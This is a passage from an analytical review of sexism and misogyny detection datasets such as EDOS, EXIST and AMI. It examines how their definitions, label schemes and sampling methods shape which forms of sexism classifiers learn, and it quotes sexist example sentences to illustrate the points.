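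Glick and Fiske, Swim, Tougas and Manne disagree about where the boundaries lie, but none of them returns to the older view that sexism is simply dislike of women. Each identifies more than one thing to measure and describes forms of sexism that a person can express politely. A compliment can express benevolent sexism, and a calm remark that women have already achieved equality can express modern sexism. Tone may help a reader identify hostility, but recognizing the other forms requires working out what the sentence assumes about women.

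## How datasets define sexism and misogyny

Many people who build sexism classifiers start from a dataset of texts that someone else has already labelled, rather than from the work of Glick and Fiske, Tougas or Manne. They inherit whatever the dataset's makers meant by sexism. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, reviewed research of this kind from 2012 to 2022.

The reviewers found 1,745 records in an index of published research and an archive of preprints, and added 72 from other sources. A program grouped the papers by topic, using their titles and abstracts. The reviewers kept the group on hate speech detection in social media, read just under a hundred papers in full, and excluded those that were off topic or didn't measure sexism or misogyny. That left 45 papers. (One passage of the review gives 48, but its counts use 45.) Keeping only the hate speech group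 biases the sample, because studies that treated sexism as something milder than hate may have been placed in a different group.

Of the 45 studies, 32 used binary classification, which labels each text as sexist or not. Twenty-two used multi-class classification, which gives each text exactly one of several labels. Only four used multi-label classification, which can give a text several labels. At least nine studies must have used both binary and multi-class classification (32 + 22 − 45 = 9).

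The definitions behind these labels vary. One study in the review treats misogyny as a hate crime that grows out of a cultural hatred of females. Another defines sexism as prejudice and discrimination that pervade social life. Dutta and colleagues conclude that researchers often gave up clarity for "operational convenience", choosing definitions that brought computational benefits such as better model performance. This is a judgement from reading the papers rather than a count, but researchers do have an incentive to choose narrow definitions. Hostile sexism often depends on particular words, so programs detect it more easily than subtle sexism. A team can probably raise its F1 score without improving its program by narrowing its definition to hostile remarks.

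A few definitions also recur across many studies. Twenty-four of the studies took their labels from an existing dataset. Fourteen used tweets that Zeerak Waseem published in 2016, most famously with Dirk Hovy, and 13 used data from a series of misogyny-detection competitions. A classifier trained on those tweets measures what Waseem and Hovy meant by sexism, even if the new paper defines it differently.

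### Definitions that start from hate and abuse

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets as sexist, racist or neither, including 3,383 as sexist. They give eleven criteria for an offensive tweet but no separate definition of sexism. They derived the criteria partly by inverting a well-known list of the privileges of being white and partly from what they call common sense.

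The criteria cover slurs, attacks on a minority, attempts to silence one, and criticism of a minority that lacks a sound argument or relies on a straw man. They also cover promotion of hate speech or violent crime, blatant falsehoods about a minority, negative stereotypes, support for hashtags such as "#BanIslam", and any defence of xenophobia or sexism. Under a final criterion, an ambiguous tweet on one of these topics can qualify because of an offensive screen name.

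The list suits racism better than sexism. Women are not a minority, so anyone applying the list to sexism has to read "minority" as something like "disadvantaged group". The criterion about defending sexism uses the word that the list is supposed to explain. The list counts only negative stereotypes, so it excludes praise for women's purity or gentleness.

The criteria also leave open whether an insult to one woman is sexist. Many of the tweets came from viewers of an Australian cooking show. Waseem and Hovy labelled a tweet that called some lemon tarts "horrible" as sexist, but the gender studies student who reviewed their labels did not. Of all the disagreements between the student and Waseem and Hovy, 85% concerned sexism.

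The Automatic Misogyny Identification competitions of 2018, known as AMI, had a more detailed scheme. As Dutta and colleagues describe it, the data had five categories:

- stereotyping and objectification: oversimplified portrayals of women, or a focus on their looks
- dominance: claims of male superiority that reinforce inequality
- derailing: shifting blame away from men, or turning a conversation towards men's comfort
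- sexual harassment and threats of violence: unwanted advances, coercion and threats
- discredit: slurs or insults against women with no larger argument behind them

Three of the five categories describe aggression or contempt. Stereotyping could include flattering stereotypes, and derailing comes close to what psychologists call modern sexism. But the overall label is misogyny, and an annotator asked whether a compliment is misogynistic will probably say no before considering the categories.

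Guest and colleagues (2021) limited their definition to abuse directed at women or at a closely related group such as feminists, so it excludes remarks that are not abusive. They divided this abuse into misogynistic pejoratives, descriptions of misogynistic treatment, misogynistic derogation and gendered personal attacks, with finer subdivisions. A text can belong to more than one of these four categories.

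### The first dataset built on ambivalent sexism

Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, were the first to build a dataset on Glick and Fiske's theory. They thought the main gap in Waseem and Hovy's data was that its sexist tweets expressed only hostile sexism, and they wanted to fix this. They classified a tweet as benevolent if it "exhibits subjectively positive sentiment but is sexist", hostile if it shows explicitly negative emotion and is sexist, and "others" if it is not sexist.

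These definitions separate the two kinds of sexism but don't specify what makes a tweet sexist. For the benevolent class, Jha and Mamidi drew their criteria from the theory. They counted a tweet as benevolent if it showed protective paternalism, a belief in women's complementary virtues, or the idea that a man is incomplete without a woman's love. They identified 7,205 such tweets, but only 712 were left after they removed retweets.

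They reused older labels for the other two classes. Every tweet that Waseem and Hovy had labeled sexist became hostile, and every tweet that was neither sexist nor racist became "others". Only one of the three classes is therefore based on the theory of ambivalent sexism. The hostile class contains tweets that met, or seemed to meet, the eleven criteria, and any benevolent tweets that those criteria missed would now be in "others", the class for tweets that are not sexist.

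Some of the examples also fit the theory loosely. The example for complementary virtues is "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" In Glick and Fiske's theory, complementary virtues are good qualities that women supposedly have and men lack, such as purity. The tweet expresses surprise that the woman did well rather than attributing such a quality to her. Despite its friendly tone, this is closer to the hostile belief that men are the more capable sex.

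Tone largely separates the benevolent tweets from the hostile ones in Jha and Mamidi's dataset. When they ran a sentiment program over the tweets, it rated 83% of the benevolent ones as positive and 86% of the hostile ones as negative. This agrees with the definitions, but it leaves no class for a sexist remark in a neutral tone. For example, a flat statement that discrimination has ended is neither warm nor angry, so it fits neither sexist class, and the "others" class is only for tweets that aren't sexist.

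Other researchers have also borrowed from psychology. Samory and colleagues took their categories from a range of questionnaires. Zeinert and colleagues (2021) added neosexism to a scheme for Danish posts. According to Dutta and colleagues, it was the most common form of misogyny in the data and the source of most of the disagreements. A scheme that covered only insults and threats would have missed it.

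### EDOS and the problem of the polite compliment

Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS) has the most detailed scheme in wide use. Kirk, Yin and colleagues built it for a competition, using 20,000 posts from Reddit and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right (*SemEval-2023 Task 10*, 2023). They define a text as sexist if it contains abuse, "implicit or explicit", aimed at women because of their gender, or because of gender combined with another identity, such as being Black or Muslim. They chose the word "sexism" over "misogyny" because they use misogyny to mean expressions of hate, while sexism also includes subtler abuse and prejudice.

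The scheme has three levels. The first labels a text as sexist or not sexist. The second assigns each sexist text to one of four categories, and the third divides those categories into a total of eleven fine-grained forms, which Kirk and colleagues call vectors.

| Category | Fine-grained forms | Share of sexist texts |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | Threats of harm; encouraging others to harm women | 9% |
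| Derogation | Derogatory descriptions; expressions of disgust or hatred; dehumanising comparisons and overt sexual objectification | 47% |
| Animosity | Casual gendered slurs; claims of innate difference and stereotypes; backhanded compliments; condescending explanations or advice | 34% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Support for mistreating individual women; support for discrimination against women as a group | 10% |

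The definitions in Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy cover much of what psychologists include in sexism. Prejudiced discussion includes the denial of discrimination, which is the core of modern sexism. Backhanded compliments include any suggestion that women are innately frail, helpless or weak, which is close to protective paternalism. The description of animosity uses the term "benevolent sexism".

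The instructions to annotators are harder to reconcile with benevolent forms of sexism. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) relabelled part of EDOS for *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* and reprinted the instructions they used, taken from the original guidelines. The instructions define sexism as "abuse or negative sentiment" directed towards women because of their gender. To count as sexist, a text must refer to a woman, to women or to supporters of feminism, and must express negative sentiment against its target on the basis of gender, for instance by being insulting, threatening or prejudicial.

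Kirk and colleagues' example of a backhanded compliment is "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished". The sentence is about women, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what "negative sentiment" means. The sentence is positive in the everyday sense and in the sense that sentiment programs use. An annotator could still count it as sexist under the word "prejudicial", since the idea that women are delicate is a prejudice. The instructions warn that a joke can be sexist even when its tone is light-hearted or positive, but the reprinted text has no similar warning about compliments.

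EDOS annotators can assign a text to a category only after deciding that it is sexist, so a compliment they don't read as negative sentiment never reaches the category for backhanded compliments. That category holds 91 of the dataset's 4,854 sexist texts, or 1.9%. These figures don't show whether the definition's wording kept others out or such compliments are just rare on Gab and the parts of Reddit that the team searched.

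Casual slurs are also hard to reconcile with the first condition. "Stop being such a little bitch", another of Kirk and colleagues' examples, could easily be one man talking to another. The instructions resolve this case with a direct rule that gendered slurs count as sexist. A similar rule for compliments would have removed the conflict.

Under the instructions, "She is so lame" and a declaration of hatred for Hillary Clinton are not sexist, because neither attacks the woman's gender. Abuse of feminists is sexist, but criticism of feminism as a theory is not. Annotators must judge only the text, even if they suspect that the writer is sexist. Some of the texts that these rules exclude could still be misogynistic in Manne's sense.

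### EXIST and posts that condemn sexism

EXIST, a series of competitions on sexism in social networks that started in 2021, has a much broader definition. Its first two editions used the Oxford English Dictionary's: "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex". This definition does not require abuse or a negative tone.

Dutta and colleagues list the five categories that experts defined for EXIST. "Ideological and inequality" covers anti-feminist rhetoric and denial that the sexes are unequal. "Stereotyping and dominance" covers assertions of traditional roles or male superiority. The others are objectification, sexual violence, and "misogyny and non-sexual violence", which means hatred or aggression towards women. The categories were still in use in 2025, when *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* described a system trained on data from all the editions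 since 2021, on the assumption that the class definitions match.

The EXIST and EDOS datasets have different rules for labelling criticism of feminism. The argument that feminism is not a proper science because nobody could disprove it is a criticism of a theory, and the EDOS instructions give a nearly identical example as a text to label "not sexist". In EXIST, the first category of sexism includes content that delegitimises the feminist movement. Both positions are defensible, but a classifier trained on one dataset will make systematic errors by the standards of the other.

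Datasets differ more in how they treat posts that oppose sexism. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) describes three types of sexist tweet that EXIST distinguishes by intention. A direct tweet is sexist itself or incites sexist behaviour, a reported tweet describes a sexist situation that a woman has experienced, and a judgemental tweet criticises sexist behaviour. All three count as sexist in the yes-or-no task. The 2026 edition takes the same approach to memes. According to *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026), a meme counts as sexist if it "depicts a sexist situation or endorses sexist behavior", and the next task separates direct memes from those that condemn what they show.

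Under this definition, a woman who tweets that her manager told her to smile more has posted a sexist tweet, though EDOS would not label it sexist. Kirk and colleagues list such posts, which researchers call counter-speech, among the texts that the best systems wrongly flagged. The broad label can suit someone who wants to find every discussion of sexism. But if it is used to measure how much sexism people express, the measured amount would rise in any week when many users condemned a case of harassment. A researcher can avoid this by counting only direct posts, if the classifier also predicts intention.

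Some dataset builders reject a dataset altogether if it counts counter-speech as positive. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, looked for existing data for their study of gender-based abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, and left out a French sexism dataset for this reason.

### Six sentences under six definitions

Six invented sentences show how much a label depends on the wording of the definition. "Unclear" means that the published definition and categories do not determine the label. The columns for AMI and for Guest and colleagues follow the descriptions in the review, and the full annotator instructions may resolve some of their unclear cases.

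| Sentence | 2016 hate speech tweets | AMI | 2017 ambivalent sexism tweets | Guest and colleagues | EDOS | EXIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile generalisation: "Women are all liars." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protective compliment: "Women are precious and need a good man to protect them." | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes, by category | Yes |
| Claim of innate difference: "Men and women are born with different minds." | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes, by category | Unclear |
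| Denial of discrimination: "Women here have had equal chances for years." | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes, by category | Yes |
| Casual gendered insult: "Stop being such a bitch, Dave." | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Non-gendered insult to one woman: "She is so stupid." | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |

Only the hostile generalisation is sexist or misogynistic under all six definitions. Fifteen of the 36 cases cannot be decided from the wording of the definitions, and three more are doubtful because the EDOS categories include the sentence but the requirement of negative sentiment seems to exclude it. Another reader might answer a few cases differently, because the definitions leave so much room for interpretation.

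The protective compliment counts as sexism in Jha and Mamidi's dataset, which deliberately includes tweets like it. It also resembles half the items in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. Guest and colleagues' definition excludes it because it abuses nobody. Classifiers trained on these two datasets would therefore disagree about such compliments, and more training data would not help, because each classifier would be applying its own dataset's definition correctly.

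The claim of innate difference is hard to classify for another reason. It doesn't say which sex has the better mind or who should do what. EDOS has a fine-grained label for assertions of natural or essential differences, with a very similar example. The nearest category in EXIST requires a traditional role or a claim of male superiority, and the sentence has neither. Waseem and Hovy's criteria would cover it only as an unfounded claim that distorts people's view of women, so the annotator would first have to decide whether the claim is false, which is a difficult judgment to make while labelling tweets.

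The denial of discrimination is also a factual claim, but EXIST's definition of sexism clearly covers it. Under AMI, it could count as derailing if the writer used it to shut down a conversation about harassment, but the sentence alone doesn't show what came before it.

The insult to Dave attacks a man with a word that treats being like a woman as contemptible. Under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion and the EDOS instructions, the word determines the label. Definitions that require abuse to be directed at women may or may not cover the insult, depending on whether women as a group also count as a target. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when annotators disagreed about men who had been insulted with female slurs. After discussion, they decided that such posts are gendered but in most cases not gender-based violence, except when the slurs are so extreme that women reading them would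 probably be distressed.

Annotators marked "This woman is just stupid" as sexist, and Kirk and colleagues treat that label as an error. They admit that criticism of an individual woman is often a grey area, because readers can't always tell whether the writer means only her or is using her as a scapegoat for women in general.

*The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) presents posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, collected with activists in South Asia for a browser tool that hides abuse from the people it targets. Its annotators counted any hate speech aimed at a person of marginalised gender as gendered abuse, even if none of the words referred to gender. They couldn't see whom a post addressed, so one question asked them to suppose that the target was such a person.

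The two decisions fit different purposes. A user who wants to stop reading abuse doesn't care whether it mentions gender, and the people Arora and colleagues interviewed were willing to accept some over-blocking. For measuring sexism, the broad rule has a drawback. If every hateful message to a woman counts, a woman and a man who receive identical insults will have different amounts of "gendered abuse" recorded. The measure then can't show whether women are treated worse, which would require comparing how much abuse women and men receive.

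### What happens when sexism and misogyny merge

Some researchers use "sexism" and "misogyny" as synonyms, while others treat misogyny as an extreme form of sexism. Dutta and colleagues found that computational studies often use the terms interchangeably even when they acknowledge a difference. A dataset's name is therefore a poor indication of what it contains. In their survey of earlier schemes, Kirk and colleagues list Jha and Mamidi's work, which has "Sexist" in its title, among the studies of misogyny. They also observe that Zeinert and colleagues formally define misogyny as hate speech but in practice include largely the same content that is labelled sexism in EDOS.

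If misogyny is the extreme end of sexism, a misogyny classifier detects only the most severe sexism. A rate of sexism based on its output will be too low by an unknown amount. If a classifier is instead trained on a broad sexism dataset and its output is labeled misogyny, the rate of misogyny will be too high, because content such as a meme about women's natural gift for housework will be counted as hatred of women.

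Manne's account makes the problem worse, because for her neither term is a milder version of the other. Sexism justifies a social order and misogyny enforces it, so a merged label covers two different activities. The score for a merged label then depends on the mixture. Let w be the share of abuse among the texts labelled positive, r₁ the classifier's recall for abuse and r₂ its recall for sexist arguments. Its overall recall is

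w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂.

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of sexist abuse and 30% of sexist arguments. If abuse makes up nine-tenths of the positive texts and arguments make up the rest, overall recall is 0.84. If each makes up half, the same classifier's recall is 0.60. Neither figure shows how well it finds sexist arguments.

To find candidate posts for EDOS, Kirk and colleagues trained a helper classifier on seven existing datasets, including AMI, EXIST, and those of Guest and colleagues and Samory and colleagues. They noted that the definitions were inconsistent, reduced each dataset to its yes-or-no label, and treated "sexist" and "misogynist" as the same label. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on held-out texts, which was good enough for finding candidates, its only purpose. This shows that a model can score well on a label that combines several incompatible definitions, so a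 good score is no evidence that the label represents a single concept.

A third term, gender-based violence, has recently joined the other two. Jiang and colleagues combined 1,200 texts from EDOS with 400 from Guest and colleagues' data under this term. Of these, 299 EDOS texts were originally labelled sexist and 47 of the Guest texts misogynistic, giving 346 cases of "gender-based violence". The term comes from a framework that deliberately groups sexism, misogyny and physical violence together, and it may help people who campaign against all of them. But it is a very loose name for what is being measured, since the EDOS texts can include a mild claim that men and women think differently.

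Zhang and colleagues widen the range again by including doxxing, the exposure of someone's private information, which has 87 cases in their Swahili data. A post that publishes a woman's address may endanger her, but it needn't express any belief about women, so it falls outside sexism as Glick and Fiske measure it.

### A narrow definition is not the same fault as a binary label

The breadth of a dataset's definition of sexism and the number of labels it uses are separate choices. The definition determines which texts count as sexist, and more labels only add detail about those texts. Critics often complain that sexism classifiers are binary and that they miss subtle sexism, as though the first problem explained the second. Dutta and colleagues argue that binary models overlook theoretical nuance, and they recommend finer categories.

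Datasets can define sexism narrowly or broadly, and their labels can be binary or detailed. All four combinations exist. One study in the review used only the hostile half of Glick and Fiske's theory to label sitcom dialogue as sexist or not, so it was narrow and binary. AMI is narrow and detailed, because its five categories are all kinds of misogyny and leave out protective compliments. EXIST's first task is broad and binary, with a dictionary definition that includes stereotypes of every tone. EDOS is broad and detailed, at least judging by its list of categories.

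Definitions can also be broad in different ways, so calling one "broad" tells readers little unless they know which texts it adds. The Uli dataset has yes-or-no labels and a definition that covers a wide range of abuse, including insults that don't mention gender, but it doesn't clearly cover chivalrous remarks.

A narrow definition reduces content validity because it leaves out part of the construct. Binary labels create a different problem, since they don't show which forms of sexism a classifier misses. The EDOS test set has 970 sexist texts, of which 18 are backhanded compliments and 14 are condescending explanations or advice. A classifier could miss all 32 and still have a recall of 0.967. With only binary labels, nobody could tell that it had missed every example of two of the dataset's eleven forms of sexism.

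The competition results show that a high score on the single label can hide difficulty in telling kinds of sexism apart. The best macro-F1 was 0.87 for deciding whether a text was sexist, 0.73 for choosing among the four categories and 0.56 for choosing among the eleven forms. Part of the drop is expected, because more options allow more errors and macro-F1 gives a form with 14 test examples as much weight as one with 205. But a system that detects sexism well and often misidentifies the kind may be relying on something all the kinds share, such as words for women.

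Finer labels can reduce agreement among annotators. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports low agreement among the six annotators who labelled each EXIST meme. Measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, agreement was 0.28 on the yes-or-no question of whether a meme was sexist, about 0.19 on intention and 0.10 on the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence. Parikh and colleagues (2019) had a social scientist define 23 categories for accounts of sexism that people had experienced, then reduced them to 14 for their classifier.

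Datasets also differ in whether a text can have more than one label. Each sexist text in EDOS gets one fine-grained form, and Kirk and colleagues aimed to make these forms mutually exclusive, but a single remark can fit several. "You're too pretty to be an engineer" is a compliment, a stereotype about who becomes an engineer, and a reduction of a woman to her looks. A multi-label scheme such as EXIST's can record all three. In a multi-class scheme, the annotator must pick one, so the other two seem rarer than they are.

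The best argument for detailed labels may be that they let later researchers apply a different definition of sexism. Someone who doubts that casual slurs express sexism can remove them from EDOS, which takes out 910 texts, or 19% of the sexist class. Zhang and colleagues go further by asking first whether a post is about women or another vulnerable gender group, and only then whether it does harm. In their French data, 746 posts are gendered but only 406 fall under a category of harm. A researcher with a different idea of harm could go back to the 746 and draw the line elsewhere. This isn't possible when the first step uses a narrow definition, because polite compliments and calm denials are then labelled "not sexist" along with posts that have nothing to do with gender.

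## How the choice of texts leaves out forms of sexism

Dataset makers pick a few thousand posts from many millions before labelling starts, and most ways of picking them favour some forms of sexism over others. Annotators can apply a definition only to the texts they are given. EXIST's definition would cover the remark that women need a good man to protect them, for example, but annotators cannot label that remark if nobody collects it.

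### Why researchers rarely sample at random

The fairest way to represent a platform is to draw posts from it at random. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled from all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. They drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators read each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The Kenyan sample contained 31 hateful tweets and the Indian sample 430, and only some of these were about gender.

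At such rates, random sampling requires a great deal of labelling. If one post in 200 were sexist, a team would have to label about 970,000 posts to find 4,854 sexist ones, the number in EDOS, for which Kirk and colleagues labelled 20,000 posts.

But these rates measure hate, not sexism as psychologists define it. The *HateDay* annotators looked for attacks, abuse, threats and the promotion of violence, so they would probably have labelled a tweet calling women precious and helpless as neutral. Polite sexism could be several times more common than sexist hate, but a random sample labelled only for hate can't show whether it is.

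### What each shortcut favours

Most dataset makers try to raise the share of relevant posts before anyone labels them. They usually do this by searching for keywords, according to *BiaSWE* (2025), which presents a Swedish misogyny dataset. The keywords range from "she" to terms closely tied to the subject, such as "#MeToo". A search for slurs misses sexism that is expressed politely, which a search for "she" can find, though most of the posts it returns will be harmless.

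*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes hateful posts that the word filter misses as false negatives. These posts don't lower a classifier's test score, because the test posts have usually passed through the same filter.

Collecting posts by hashtag or topic word brings in posts about one event or quarrel. Some of these posts are sexist but contain no rude words. However, a model trained on them may learn to recognize the topic instead of the sexism. Searching forums known for hostility to women finds a lot of sexism quickly, but most of it is in the style of people who already agree with one another.

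Another shortcut is to pick posts that a program scores as toxic. This favours the kinds of content the program already recognises, and Perspective, one such program, can give polite sexist remarks low scores. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* says it was unclear whether Perspective's models had been built on any misogynistic content. Researchers who select posts by its scores rely on a definition of toxicity that they can't fully inspect.

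### The collection of EDOS

Kirk and colleagues knew about these problems and cite Yin and Zubiaga's *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a study of how keywords shape abuse datasets, as a reason not to rely on a single sampling method.

Half the posts came from Gab and half from Reddit, all written between August 2016 and October 2018. The researchers drew a million Gab posts at random from 34 million. For Reddit, they listed 81 forums (subreddits) likely to contain sexist content and kept the 24 with at least 100,000 comments. They drew 250,000 comments from each of four groups: incels, who resent women for not being interested in them; Men Going Their Own Way, who think women and feminism have corrupted society; men's rights activists; and pick-up artists.

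From each pool of a million they chose 10,000 posts by six methods:

- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword, such as "bitch"
- 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a topic word, such as "she" or "girl"
- 1,000 spread evenly over the deciles of Perspective's toxicity score
- 1,000 spread evenly over the deciles of the score from their own helper classifier
- 1,000 on which those two scores differed by at least 0.8
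- 5,000 chosen by topic words combined with other Perspective scores, for example "girl" with the score for identity attacks

So methods that used keywords, Perspective or both supplied 9,000 of each 10,000 posts. These posts don't necessarily all lean towards abuse. Sampling by decile takes as many posts from the bottom of the toxicity scale as from the top, and the fifth method could select polite sexism that Perspective missed and the helper classifier flagged. But "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" contains no slur and probably gets low scores for identity attack and sexual explicitness. If the last method favoured high scores, as its examples suggest, the three methods that supplied 7,000 of each 10,000 posts would rarely select a sentence like this.

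The choice of communities probably left out some forms of sexism too. Kirk and colleagues write that they intentionally sampled users they expected to be male, Western and right-leaning, with extreme views about women. Men on an incel forum mostly talk about women rather than to them, so they have few chances to explain something condescendingly to a woman. Chivalrous praise is also more likely in a birthday message than in a post by a man who has sworn off relationships.

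About 24% of the posts turned out to be sexist. The table adds up the training, development and test sets.

| Form of sexism | Training set | Whole dataset | Share of sexist posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory descriptions | 717 | 1,024 | 21% |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 961 | 20% |
| Casual gendered slurs | 637 | 910 | 19% |
| Innate differences and stereotypes | 417 | 596 | 12% |
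| Support for discrimination against women as a group | 258 | 368 | 8% |
| Encouraging harm | 254 | 363 | 7% |
| Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 200 | 286 | 6% |
| Support for mistreating individual women | 75 | 107 | 2% |
| Backhanded compliments | 64 | 91 | 2% |
| Threats of harm | 56 | 80 | 2% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 47 | 68 | 1% |

Derogatory descriptions and aggressive attacks account for 1,985 posts, compared with 91 for backhanded compliments. Even the animosity category, which is meant for implicit or subtle sexism, consists mostly of casual slurs (910 of 1,665 posts). Two of the six methods for selecting posts searched for sexist keywords. But the count of 91 probably understates benevolent sexism, because each post has only one fine-grained label, and a remark about women's natural gift for caring may be labelled as a claim about innate differences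 instead.

### What a model can learn from 64 examples

The EDOS training set has 14,000 posts, and 64 of them are backhanded compliments. Training usually reduces the average error over all the posts, and these compliments make up less than 0.5% of them, so treating all praise of women as harmless barely raises a model's average error.

A model can still learn something from 64 examples. A model such as BERT has already learned from other text that "delicate" and "fragile" mean similar things, so it can recognise a pattern even when the wording differs from the labelled examples. But the category includes several patterns, such as praise that reduces a woman to her looks, surprise that a woman is competent, and the idea that women are frail. If the 64 were split evenly among just these three, the model would have about 21 examples of each. It would also have to distinguish them from any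 ordinary compliments among the 10,602 training posts that are not sexist. It will probably learn some turns of phrase but is much less likely to learn the assumption about women that connects them.

The test set has only 18 backhanded compliments, too few to measure a classifier's performance on them well. If a classifier detects nine of them, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 26% to 74%.

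### A cooking show and a few search phrases

Waseem and Hovy used a narrower source: tweets retrieved with 17 search terms. They chose the terms by searching Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about minorities, then noting which words recurred in hateful tweets. The terms included "feminazi", "notallmen", "gamergate" and "MKR" (*My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show). They retrieved 136,052 tweets in two months and labelled about an eighth of them.

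Waseem and Hovy searched for more than slurs, and they also wanted tweets that used suspect words innocently. But viewers of the television show My Kitchen Rules wrote many of the sexist tweets, which Waseem and Hovy call a sampling effect. "#mkr" and "kat", the name of a contestant, are among the five most frequent terms in the sexist tweets. The 17 search terms would have returned a boss's patronising remarks or a husband's protective ones only by accident.

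Jha and Mamidi looked for benevolent sexism by searching for phrases they associated with it, such as "like a man", "smart for a girl" and "love of a woman", and for hashtags such as "#womensday". They collected 95,292 tweets, including 712 different benevolently sexist tweets that each appeared about ten times on average.

The search phrases clearly shaped the benevolent class. Jha and Mamidi list its nine most frequent three-word sequences, leaving out small words such as "a" and "of", and four contain a search phrase. Two others, "act like lady" and "like lady think", match the title of a popular advice book, *Act Like a Lady, Think Like a Man*. The class seems to contain many variants of a few sayings, and benevolent sexism in other words is missing unless it appeared with one of the hashtags.

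The dataset also left out about 88,000 tweets that matched the search but were not benevolently sexist. These presumably included many harmless uses of "like a man", which would have been ideal examples of what not to flag. The "others" class was instead borrowed from Waseem and Hovy, who used different search terms. A program could therefore do well by treating "like a man" as a sign of benevolent sexism. One of the paper's models had a precision of 0.97 on the benevolent class, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

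### Research on sampling bias

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019), one of the first studies of this problem, compared six abuse datasets. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Many of its tweets were about women's role in sport, especially as football commentators.

To see what a classifier had learned from these tweets, the researchers gave it 500 new ones that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were. When they removed 25 topic words from the original data, the macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

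They also found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. One was called "Yes You're Sexist", so it may have been repeating other people's sexism to expose it.

Some of their results conflict with the idea that searching favours crude abuse. In three datasets that started from roughly random samples, 65% to 77% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive words, compared with 33% to 51% in the three datasets built around chosen topics. Topic searches seemed to bring in more implicit abuse, though they also tied that abuse to the topics.

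Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets came from different websites, which might explain the differences. They tried both near-random and topic sampling on each of two large collections of comments. Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples, where F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.66 to 0.52 in Wikipedia discussions and from 0.34 to 0.29 on the Civil Comments platform. But the F1 scores for the two collections differed by 0.32 under near-random sampling alone. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling strategy.

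Their point seems to hold for sexism too. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) searched debates from 1803 to 2005 for terms such as "votes for women" and found 6,531 speeches. Annotators marked 66 of a random sample of 300 as sexist. Of these, 54 (82%) contained benevolent sexism and 28 contained hostile sexism, including 16 that contained both. The 82% isn't directly comparable with the 2% in EDOS, because the annotators used Glick and Fiske's categories, which are broader than "backhanded compliments", and half the speeches ran to 890 words or more. Even so, someone who read only these speeches would think sexism was mostly benevolent.

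### What newer datasets do

In *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper, Wiegand and others argue that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn, and they propose studying its subtypes one by one. Some dataset makers have looked for subtler sexism in new sources. *BiaSWE* mentions the Biasly dataset, which draws on the scripts of North American films. *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) describes asking native speakers for everyday sexist expressions, which can turn up remarks that a search for slurs would miss. But the project also adapted EDOS posts from English, so it inherits some of the choices made in building that dataset.

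Other new datasets still draw their texts from a single media controversy. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), for example, uses comments on Facebook posts about one involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. *GENDIS* (2026) covers YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its annotators first mark whether a comment is gender-related, and containing "he" or "her" is enough to qualify. They then label it negative, positive or neutral, so compliments can at least be identified as a group.

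Collecting more posts of the usual kind may not improve detection much. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups targeted by hate in their random samples with the groups that hate speech datasets focus on. Detection was better where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve languages and countries, but it had no significant link to the amount of labelled data. Twelve cases are not many, but the result suggests that a dataset's content matters more than its size.

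### Whether the imbalance is real

Kirk and colleagues chose not to balance the categories in their dataset, which has 91 backhanded compliments, because they say different types of sexism occur at very different rates. This is a reasonable defence. If backhanded compliments are rare online, a dataset with few of them is accurate, and a classifier's weakness on them will cause few mistakes in practice.

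They may be right, but their dataset can't show it. Let p be the true share of one form among all the sexist posts in the pool, s the chance that the sampling methods select a post of that form, and t the chance that they select any other sexist post. The form's expected share in the dataset is roughly

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × t).

The 91 backhanded compliments make up 1.9% of the sexist posts in the dataset, but their true share can't be inferred without knowing how likely the methods were to select them. If the methods were equally likely to select every sexist post, the true share is also about 1.9%. If they were ten times less likely to select a backhanded compliment than another sexist post, the true share is about 16%. Both estimates also assume that annotators recognise every form of sexism equally well. Wiegand and colleagues raise the same doubt about explicit abuse, which may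 be the most common kind on social media or just the kind that annotators notice most easily.

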